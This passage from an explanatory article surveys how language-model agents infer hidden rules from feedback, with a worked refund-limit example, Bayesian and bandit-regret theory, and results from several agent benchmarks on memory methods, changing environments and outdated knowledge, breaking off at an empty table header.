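Repeating each test three times and going with the majority reply takes 18 requests and still gives the wrong limit 16% of the time. A better method is to keep a probability for every possible limit and test the amount that divides the total probability in half. After each reply, the agent multiplies the probability of every limit that fits the reply by 0.9 and of every other limit by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A wrong reply then lowers the probability of the true limit without ruling it out.

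The refund interface is easier to learn from than this. It never pays a sum above its limit, so an acceptance always shows that the sum is within the limit. Only the 10% of permitted refunds that fail for other reasons can mislead the agent. Each reply therefore gives up to 0.76 bits of information, so the agent needs at least 8 requests to find the limit. However, to check a doubtful rejection, the agent has to wait for another customer with a similar refund, because retrying the same refund would fail again if the cause was an expired card.

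*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on finding a hidden word from a fixed set of 157 by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A model that halved the remaining words with each question would need at most eight questions and could name the word on its ninth turn. That would earn about 0.30 if the paper's score is defined in the usual way. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.24 to 0.26, equivalent to finding the word every time on about turn 13 to 16. The comparison is rough because complete misses also lower the score, and each model answered its own questions and may sometimes have answered wrongly.

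After each model played five practice games and used them to write itself a strategy, scores rose by 4% to 6%. The gain could be due to chance, since there were 32 test games per setting. Eight people who played for comparison improved faster and more steadily. The models are several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

### Why unexpected rules take longer

So far all 64 limits have been equally likely. More generally, the agent needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to establish a rule to which it gives a prior probability $p$. Suppose it expects round numbers and gives each of the six multiples of 50 a probability of 1/8, leaving 1/4 to be shared among the other 58 limits. It then needs 3 bits to establish a limit of 100 euros and nearly 8 to establish one of 115 euros. The average falls from 6 bits to 4.2 if shops choose limits in this way, but the agent's expectations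 slow it down if they don't.

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner combines expectation and evidence. For a rule $r$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are independent once the rule is given,

$$P(r \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid r).$$

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in their context. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Given a prompt full of examples, the model infers their shared task in the same way. The researchers proved that this can happen for an artificial source of text and reproduced it in small models trained on such text. If their account is right, pretraining largely determines a rule's prior probability, $P(r)$, and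 a model needs more examples to infer a rule that is rare in its training text.

Later work suggests that in-context learning matches Bayesian inference only loosely at best. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a condition that Bayesian learners should meet. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner that generates further observations from its own predictions should, on average, keep the same forecast. The models they tested violated this condition, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. Bayes' rule is therefore useful for predicting which rules will be hard to learn, but less useful for predicting exactly how many trials a model will need.

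Suppose an agent works in an office where stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of hard work, the two rules always predict opposite results, and 10% of results are misleading. Each result in favour of the lunch rule multiplies its odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. After three such results in a row, hard work is still slightly ahead, but after the fourth, the lunch rule is ahead by almost 7 to 1. An agent with no initial preference would have reached 9 to 1 after the first.

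If results are never misleading, one clear test is enough, however confident the agent was, as long as it runs the test and believes the result. An agent that never considers stealing lunch, for example, gets no evidence about whether it works. Strong expectations can therefore slow learning by making the agent discount contrary evidence or keeping it from looking for any.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as positive reviews marked negative. Small models largely ignored the reversal and kept to the usual meaning, while large ones could follow the examples. This fits the idea that prior knowledge makes it harder for models to learn from contrary evidence, but it also shows that more capable models can overcome this difficulty.

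### Hidden rules in text games

The office is one of the games in Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026. In another game, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and learns his tastes from which ones he accepts. Each game gives the goal and the permitted actions, has deterministic outcomes, and reports a score at the end of each episode. Because the rules stay fixed, the games test how agents infer an unfamiliar rule without requiring them to notice a change.

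A run lasts five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games. Every agent gets three runs per game and keeps no memory between them. Li and colleagues scale scores so that 100 is roughly the best achievable result, and give each of the five hardest games three times the weight of any other game. They ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

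In the table, the peak is the best score within a run, averaged over runs, and the slope is the improvement per episode.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 5.7 |
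| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Five best humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| All eligible humans | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.7 |

The other five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had peaks between 54 and 72.

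Agents can learn unfamiliar rules within a few episodes. In PrimordialSoup, where players find chemical recipes on a limited budget, GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score in all three runs, on average in the third episode. A control supports the view that experience causes the improvement. When Li and colleagues erased the agents' memory after every episode, Kimi K3's slope of improvement was only 0.4 and Opus 5's was slightly negative.

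Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent, but they selected these humans by peak score from the 21 to 30 students who played each game. The agents' figures are averages of three unselected runs. Picking the best of 25 agent runs would have raised the agents' peaks too, and the best humans' lead of 2.5 points over Opus 5 in Claude Code is smaller than that agent's typical variation between runs (4.4 points). Every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini had a higher peak than the average student. Agents could also use code, which helped them in some games, while the students could not. In Model Auditor, where players predict the outputs of an unknown machine, Opus 5 wrote programs to search for the formula and check that no other formula fitted.

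The harness matters about as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak was 17 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, and its slope was 50% larger, so a learning speed describes a particular combination of model and harness. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to companies training their models on their own harnesses, but they did not test this explanation.

### Keeping the record or a summary

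To learn across episodes, an agent needs some record of what it tried. Li and colleagues compared several kinds of record using the same model. The simplest puts the complete histories of earlier episodes into the prompt. Reflexion adds lessons that the model writes after each episode, and ReasoningBank extracts reusable pieces of reasoning from both successes and failures. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful episodes into step-by-step procedures.

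| Method | Kimi K3: peak / mean / slope | Claude Opus 5: peak / mean / slope |
|---|---|---|
| Complete histories | 63.3 / 48.0 / 4.7 | 60.9 / 48.2 / 2.9 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 / 48.0 / 1.0 | 66.1 / 51.3 / 2.5 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 / 40.4 / 3.4 | 64.8 / 48.8 / 2.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 / 40.1 / 2.6 | 60.2 / 45.3 / 2.9 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 / 37.0 / 0.6 | 50.7 / 37.8 / 0.4 |
| No memory | 54.7 / 31.9 / 0.4 | 53.4 / 36.6 / −1.1 |

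With Kimi K3, complete histories matched or beat every other method on mean, slope and peak score, although their lead in peak score was well within the variation between runs. With Opus 5, they led on none of these measures. When results were averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, complete histories had the highest mean and slope but not the highest peak. Plain histories can therefore compete with more elaborate methods, but these results do not establish that histories are generally better.

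A run of GemForge, in which players combine ingredients into gems, shows how a summary can go wrong. Opus 5 with EvoTest tried to combine jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited combining any gems of that level or the next one up, including pairs it had not tried. The agent scored 81 in the second episode and 83 in each of the last three, against a best possible score of 791. In terms of Bayes' rule, one failed pair had reduced the probability of many other rules to almost zero. The complete history would have shown that the agent had tried only that pair. Li and colleagues caution that such cases don't prove that summarising explains the overall difference.

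Wang, Guo and colleagues found the opposite in pilot tests of their older models, where a strategy of about 250 words or word fragments worked better than the full history of five games. Perhaps newer models make better use of long contexts, or the word game has a more general lesson to extract. Neither study varied these factors separately.

OpenCode, which lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback, beat all of these methods with Kimi K3 and Opus 5. With GPT-5 Mini, it did worse than having no memory (34.0 against 48.7 at the peak). Letting a model decide how to use its experience seems to help only if the model is good enough at deciding.

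### Knowing what worked without knowing why

Half of the games have changing scenes. To measure how much these changes slow learning, Li and colleagues also ran those games with the same scene every time, using ten episodes in each condition.

| Agent | Slope, same scene | Slope, changing scene |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.5 | 2.3 |
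| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Of the seven models tested in OpenCode, all except Qwen learned more slowly when the scene changed. The difference for each model is uncertain because slopes vary considerably from run to run.

Judging from the logs, the slowdown may occur because some agents don't work out which details matter. In Poisoner, one GPT-5 Mini agent wrote itself a rule to serve the first dish on the menu and kept following it, although the first dish changed and the king sometimes rejected it. Kimi K3 compared the dishes that the king had accepted, concluded that sourness made no difference, and then tested temperature and saltiness. The refund agent could make GPT-5 Mini's mistake by noting which customer's refund failed instead of the amount. In the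 office game, Opus 5 learned which desk decorations revealed a boss's preferences and scored 137 with new bosses, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch and scored 67.

An agent can know the rule and still make poor decisions. In Haunted Inn, players assign guests to rooms under hidden taboos. One Opus 5 agent stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms one guest at a time, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Its score rose only from 100 to 115, and the guest list was different, so it is unclear how much the new plan helped.

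Agents also tended to settle for a method that partly worked. After one failed combination in GemForge, an Opus 5 agent in OpenCode declared its list of recipes complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points. Across the fixed games, Opus 5 agents repeated more of their actions from one episode to the next than the top three humans did. After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for the agents (52 of 238). This is weak evidence that the humans explored better, because the numbers are small and one of the six agent types had no memory between episodes.

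### Counting actions against people

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how many actions an agent needs to master an unfamiliar game. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

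Ten people tried each game, and the human baseline $h$ for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If an agent needs $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

as *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula from the official scorer. On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes the first three of five levels at human speed therefore scores $6/15 = 40\%$.

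At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The official runs stopped an agent after five times the number of actions humans took, so any completed level scored at least 4%. The model's low score therefore means that it completed hardly any levels, rather than completing them slowly.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to a harness that discarded the model's earlier reasoning between moves and cut off long histories. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the histories instead, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own model, but later tests by the benchmark's organisers are consistent with its results.

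On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's scores on non-public games under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. Both were records. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large at the maximum setting, where the model scored 62.7% and 98.6%.

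With the Standard harness, thinking more between moves raised the score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. It also reduced the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the agent needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, the agent scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. An agent that retains its reasoning can presumably build on earlier conclusions about the rules instead of working them out again. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state.

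The organisers also state that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A run that did so would score close to 100%, so this figure probably describes the Provider Adapter.

It is unclear how much of the jump from 0.50% to 62.7% reflects faster learning from experience. A company can train a model on similar games, and the Foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Small differences in score may also reflect changes to the benchmark. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that the organisers changed the public scoring method and republished fifteen games on 14 April, which raised the human action counts in those games by an average of 15.8%. Neither change could account for most of the jump.

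The result is also weak evidence of how well agents learn from acceptances and rejections alone. A single grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can carry up to 16,384 bits, although most of it is predictable, while each reply from the refund interface carries at most one bit. Even an agent with Astra's skill at building models of a game would still need at least six replies to identify the right limit among 64 equally likely ones.

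### Hidden rules in a world that keeps changing

The games in Learn2Play Bench keep their rules fixed, but a deployed agent may have to work out a rule while other things change around it. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tests agents in this situation. An agent moves through a grid, sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it, and has to collect three key fragments and open a door within about 200 steps. Some observations are wrong and some moves fail. Every 25 steps the "weather" changes how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to another place, and every 100 steps its own abilities change.

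The hidden rule determines what happens when the agent activates a special tile. If the agent has plenty of energy, it gets a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too. Otherwise the tile turns into empty floor. The map normally starts with two special tiles and two key fragments, so the agent usually has to get the third fragment from a special tile or an unexplored cell.

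Each model played 50 games on each grid size, with the following success rates:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The models won at most half of their games even on the smallest grid, but these success rates don't measure how well they inferred the rule. Two activations are too few to learn a rule that depends on energy, nearby hazards and chance. Even an agent that knew the rule and kept its energy high would get nothing from either tile a quarter of the time. The differences between the leading models are also uncertain, because with 50 games a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

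All the models except Qwen3 gathered most of their information at the start and then mainly moved around, even though conditions changed every 25 steps. GPT-5 Mini made the most early scans and needed the fewest steps when it won, but it won less often than the other three models on the two smaller grids. Qwen3, which ran without a reasoning mode, used much of its energy activating tiles early on.

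Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found that some disruption appeared to help. GPT-5.2, for example, won almost every game when it jumped to a new place every 10 steps. Each setting had only five games, so chance could explain many of these patterns. The study also provides little evidence about changes in the agent's own abilities. Among the four better models, successful games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most ended before the first such change at step 100.

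## Letting go of outdated knowledge

After the refund agent has found the new limit of 100 euros, its files still hold perhaps a thousand results from when the limit was 200. If it gives the old results full weight, they will outweigh the new ones for a long time. If it deletes them, it also loses the information in them that is still true and must base its estimates on a handful of recent requests. Statisticians have worked out how much past data to use when conditions change at a known pace. In experiments, language-model agents have made both mistakes, relying too heavily on old information and discarding too much of it.

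### How far back to look

Take gradual change first. Suppose the payment service is slowly getting less reliable, so that the probability of a successful instant payment falls by $v$ with every request. The agent estimates this probability as the share of its last $W$ requests that succeeded. The results in this window are on average about $W/2$ requests old, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about $vW/2$. It also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{W}$. The error is therefore roughly

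$$E(W) \approx \frac{vW}{2} + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v/2 = 0.25\,W^{-3/2}$, so the best window is

$$W^{\star} = \left(\frac{0.5}{v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

For $v = 0.001$, which takes the success rate from 90% to 80% in 100 requests, this is about 63 requests.

| Window | Error from staleness | Error from noise | Total |
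|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 0.5 points | 15.8 points | 16.3 points |
| 63 requests | 3.1 points | 6.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 250 requests | 12.5 points | 3.2 points | 15.7 points |

Even with the best window, the estimate is off by about 9 percentage points. The smallest possible error, $0.75\,(2v)^{1/3}$, shrinks only with the cube root of the drift. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be 292 requests and the error would still be over 4 points.

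Adding the two errors together is crude. Minimising the mean squared error instead gives a window of 79 requests, with the same dependence on $v$. An agent that knew the drift was steady could also do better by fitting a trend and extrapolating it, so the window is meant for drift whose direction the agent cannot predict.

### From the window to a limit on regret

The same trade-off limits how well an agent can act. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) lets these averages change at any time but caps the total change over $T$ trials at a variation budget $V$. The total is the sum of each trial's largest change in any option's average reward.

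If the change is spread evenly, the drift per trial is $v = V/T$. The window estimate is then off by an amount proportional to $(V/T)^{1/3}$, and an agent that chooses between options on such estimates loses about that much per trial. Over $T$ trials, its regret is of the order

$$T \times \left(\frac{V}{T}\right)^{1/3} = V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With $K$ options, each gets only a share of the trials, and the same calculation gives $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

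This sketch shows roughly what a good agent can achieve, and Besbes and colleagues proved that no agent can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Their proof divides the trials into batches of length $\Delta$. In each batch, one randomly chosen option has an average reward of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ and the others have an average reward of $\tfrac12$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, the batch ends before the agent can reliably tell which option is best, so it loses about $\varepsilon\Delta = \sqrt{\Delta}$ per batch, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ overall. Shorter batches would increase the total loss, but each new batch uses up about $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so $\Delta$ can't be much less than $(T/V)^{2/3}$. Substituting this value gives $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ again. Besbes and colleagues also built an algorithm that reaches this rate, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of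 $K$.

Suppose the budget stays at $V = 1$ while the number of trials rises from 1,000 to 8,000. The regret then grows only fourfold, so the average regret per trial halves. But if the drift per trial stays the same, $V$ also grows eightfold, and so does the regret. Under constant drift, the average regret per trial therefore doesn't fall as the agent gains experience.

### Sudden changes

The refund limit does not drift. It changes at once and then stays put, perhaps for months. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed this case, in which average rewards are constant except at a few unknown moments. One of their algorithms, sliding-window UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), chooses the option $i$ with the highest value of

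$$\bar{X}_t(\tau, i) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log \min(t,\tau)}{N_t(\tau, i)}}.$$

The first term is the option's average reward over the last $\tau$ trials. The second is a bonus that gets larger the fewer times the agent has chosen the option in those trials, where $N_t(\tau,i)$ is that number of times, $B$ is the largest possible reward and $\xi$ is a constant. As old trials leave the window, the bonus for an option the agent has stopped choosing rises until the agent tries it again. With this rule, the refund agent would make the occasional test payments it needs to notice a raised limit.

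Their other algorithm multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor $\gamma < 1$ at each trial, which gives it an effective memory of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ trials. Over $T$ trials with $\Upsilon$ changes, the bound on its wrong choices contains one term proportional to $T(1-\gamma)$, for relearning what it has forgotten, and another proportional to $\Upsilon/(1-\gamma)$, for recovering from the changes. The two terms balance when the memory is about $\sqrt{T/\Upsilon}$ trials long, or about 50 trials for four changes in 10,000 trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}$.

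If nothing changes, a good algorithm can keep its regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\log T$. Garivier and Moulines proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when changes occur. They also proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret in the unchanging case will have regret of at least the order of $T/\log T$ once changes occur, which is nearly as bad as never adapting. Such an algorithm rarely tries options that once looked worse, so it is likely to miss an improvement in one of them.

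Gradual drift is harder than a few sudden changes because it resembles a long series of small ones. The worst case constructed by Besbes and colleagues has about $V^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ changes. Substituting this for $\Upsilon$, the number of changes, in $\sqrt{\Upsilon T}$ gives the rate for gradual drift, $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so both rates follow from the same trade-off.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that, even with at most one change, no fixed window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible worst-case growth of regret. A short window discards useful results, while a long one keeps misleading results from before the change. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee because that guarantee weakens as the options become closer in value.

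Choosing a window also requires some idea of how much change to expect. One remedy is to have the algorithm learn the window length from its results. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) reports simulations in which such an algorithm had much smaller regret than sliding-window UCB when neither was given the amount of drift beforehand.

### What carries over to language-model agents

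The lower limits apply to every agent that chooses based on past results, including a language model, provided that its task is a bandit problem. Most tasks differ from bandit problems in ways that help the agent. A rejected refund of 150 euros is good evidence about one of 180, whereas a bandit algorithm learns nothing about one option by trying another. Error messages can also give the agent far more information than a single reward. Other differences make the task harder. An agent's actions can create new problems, such as a refund paid twice, whereas pulling one slot machine does not affect the next pull.

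The performance guarantees carry over less well to language-model agents, because they apply to algorithms that drop old results on a fixed schedule. A harness can delete an agent's old notes, but it can't delete what the model learned in training. A model that reads a long history also doesn't necessarily give less weight to older entries.

Forgetting by age also discards old results regardless of whether they still apply. A window of 63 requests would remove the refund agent's outdated limit, but it might also remove the only record of how to look up an order from a discontinued product line. The agent needs to know which old results conflict with the current rule, and age is weak evidence of a conflict.

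### When old data is wrong

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* that separates two ways in which old data can fail. Let $h$ be a rule for predicting the right answer, chosen from a set of candidates, and let $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ be its error rates before and after a change. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac12\, d(\text{old},\text{new}) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\bigl[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h') + \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\bigr].$$

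The error on new cases is at most the error on old cases, plus a term in $d$ for how far the mix of cases has shifted, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both periods. Two candidate rules may disagree more often in one period than in the other, and half of $d$ is the largest such difference for any pair of rules.

The shift term matters when the rule stays the same but the cases change. Suppose the limit is still 200 euros, but the agent has estimated it at 190 because only 1% of refunds fell between those amounts. Its error rate is 1%. After Christmas, 30% of refunds fall in that range, so its error rate rises to 30%, and the shift term covers the extra 29 percentage points. More experience under the old conditions would have helped, because the agent would eventually have seen enough refunds of 195 euros to correct its estimate.

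When the shop lowers the limit to 100 euros, the mix of cases stays the same, so $d$ is zero. But the right answer changes for the 44% of requests between 100 and 200 euros. Any single rule gets each of these requests wrong in one period or the other, so $\lambda$ is 0.44. Leaving aside random failures, the old rule made no errors before the change and gets 44% of requests wrong afterwards, which equals the bound. More old data cannot reduce $\lambda$ and only makes the agent more certain of a rule that no longer applies.

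This certainty can last a long time if the agent averages old and new results. Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 requests for between 100 and 200 euros under the old limit, and 90% of them succeeded. After the change, all such requests fail. If the agent weights every result equally, its estimated success rate for this range falls below 50% only after another 800 requests. If it averages only the last 63 results, this takes 28 requests. An agent that tracks this range separately can detect the change after about seven requests, and then discard the old results for this range only.

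Estimating $\lambda$ requires results from after the change. Once a language model has some, it can read its records and reason about which ones the new results contradict.

### After a database migration

Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents use this option. It covers software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease forecasting, database querying, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar product-review database with cryptic column names. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns a higher score if the agent used fewer queries.

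After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column remains. For musical instruments, separate year and month columns replace the review timestamps, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear. One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some of its rows, while a new table takes over its role. A query that uses the old table name should fail visibly, but one that uses the old price column still runs and returns plausible, outdated numbers. The agent can discover that change only from a wrong answer or by inspecting the database again.

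The researchers tested several ways of keeping experience. Full history preserves the whole conversation. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex compress long conversations automatically. The table gives each agent's gain over its own fresh-start score, as a share of the largest gain possible.

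| Model | Memory | Gain, all six tasks | Gain, database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 19% |
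| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | 19% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, and full history was also competitive in Learn2Play Bench. It did outperform ACE and the notepad with GPT-5.4, but Mem0 had the same overall gain and a larger gain on the database task. Full history had a higher average score than Mem0 across the six tasks, although the uncertainty is large.

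The paper gives no separate average for the 20 questions after the migration. Its closest measure splits the gain into "stability", the gain on the first problem under each new set of conditions, and "plasticity", the gain on all later problems. ACE, and full history with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, so what they had learned helped little immediately after a change. In the database task, however, stability depends only on question 21, the first after the migration, because at question 1 there is no experience to draw on.

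The poker task gives clearer signs that old experience can do harm. The agent plays 120 hands against an opponent whose style changes four times. One style is to call every bet, and another is to fold everything but strong hands. Five of the twelve agents won less with their accumulated experience than when they started each hand fresh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand) with a notepad, compared with 317 without memory. With full history, the same model did slightly better than without memory. Outdated notes about the opponent's earlier styles are a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test this, and they ran the fresh-start version only once.

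Some agents reportedly formed a false belief early on and kept it even after learning that their answers were wrong, though no frequency is given. Other agents overreacted. In the sales task, underlying growth rates are constant. After scoring 0.945 on one forecast, an agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. The next score was 0.936, so it switched to a forecast that rose from 321 to 580 over five years. It was reacting only to its latest score, which is a window of one trial in the window calculation. A general instruction to trust recent evidence more would help agents that keep false beliefs but harm those that overreact.

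### Changed tools without old habits

Performance can also fall after a change when the agent has nothing to unlearn. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They examined 515 tool servers with 9,273 past versions and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

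For the benchmark, a language model rewrote 123 servers in up to five rounds by adding tools, changing parameters or revising descriptions, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions after three and five rounds. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
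|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. But every run started afresh, so the agent had no outdated experience that could mislead it. The changes were also not hidden, because the agent received the current tool descriptions before it began.

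Part of the loss seems to come from a more complicated set of tools. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.13. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and found every train. When a revised description included the option to look up station codes, the agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

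Another part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They generated them for the original servers and checked that agents could complete them there, which favours the original versions. A further test supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues ran 86 tasks on real historical versions of 50 servers, the three leading models scored between 4.1% and 12.3% lower than on the current versions. If updates made tools harder to use, agents should have done better on the older versions. A poor fit between the tasks and the version would explain lower scores on both updated and older servers. The researchers instead take the result as confirmation that real updates cause the same difficulties.

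A drop in a deployed agent's performance after an update is therefore weak evidence that its beliefs are outdated. The agent's gain on the new version would show whether its experience caused the drop.

### Keeping rules that no longer apply

Deleting an outdated rule can be a mistake too, because the rule may still apply elsewhere. For example, the shop may lower its refund limit in Germany but not in Spain. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent memories keep only the latest state, so an update overwrites a rule that may still hold for an older software release, for another organisation or after a rollback. The agent then loses both the rule and the record of when it applied.

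The benchmark arranges tasks in chains of successive versions. The terminal set has 89 command-line tasks, each with up to five versions that share the same goal. In one task, the goal is to publish a web page, but the file location, permissions and deployment method change. The software set follows 12 code repositories through 50 chains of real updates. The preference set has 505 questions about ten simulated users, whose tastes change over conversations of roughly 600 messages. One user likes strenuous hikes, avoids them after an injury and later takes up gentle walks.

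On average, eight models solved 39.6% of individual steps. Chain accuracy is stricter, since in the terminal and preference sets a chain counts only if the agent gets every step right. In the software set, it is the share of steps solved before the first failure. The table also shows results with EvoMem, the researchers' own memory method.

| | Steps | Steps with EvoMem | Chains | Chains with EvoMem |
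|---|---|---|---|---|
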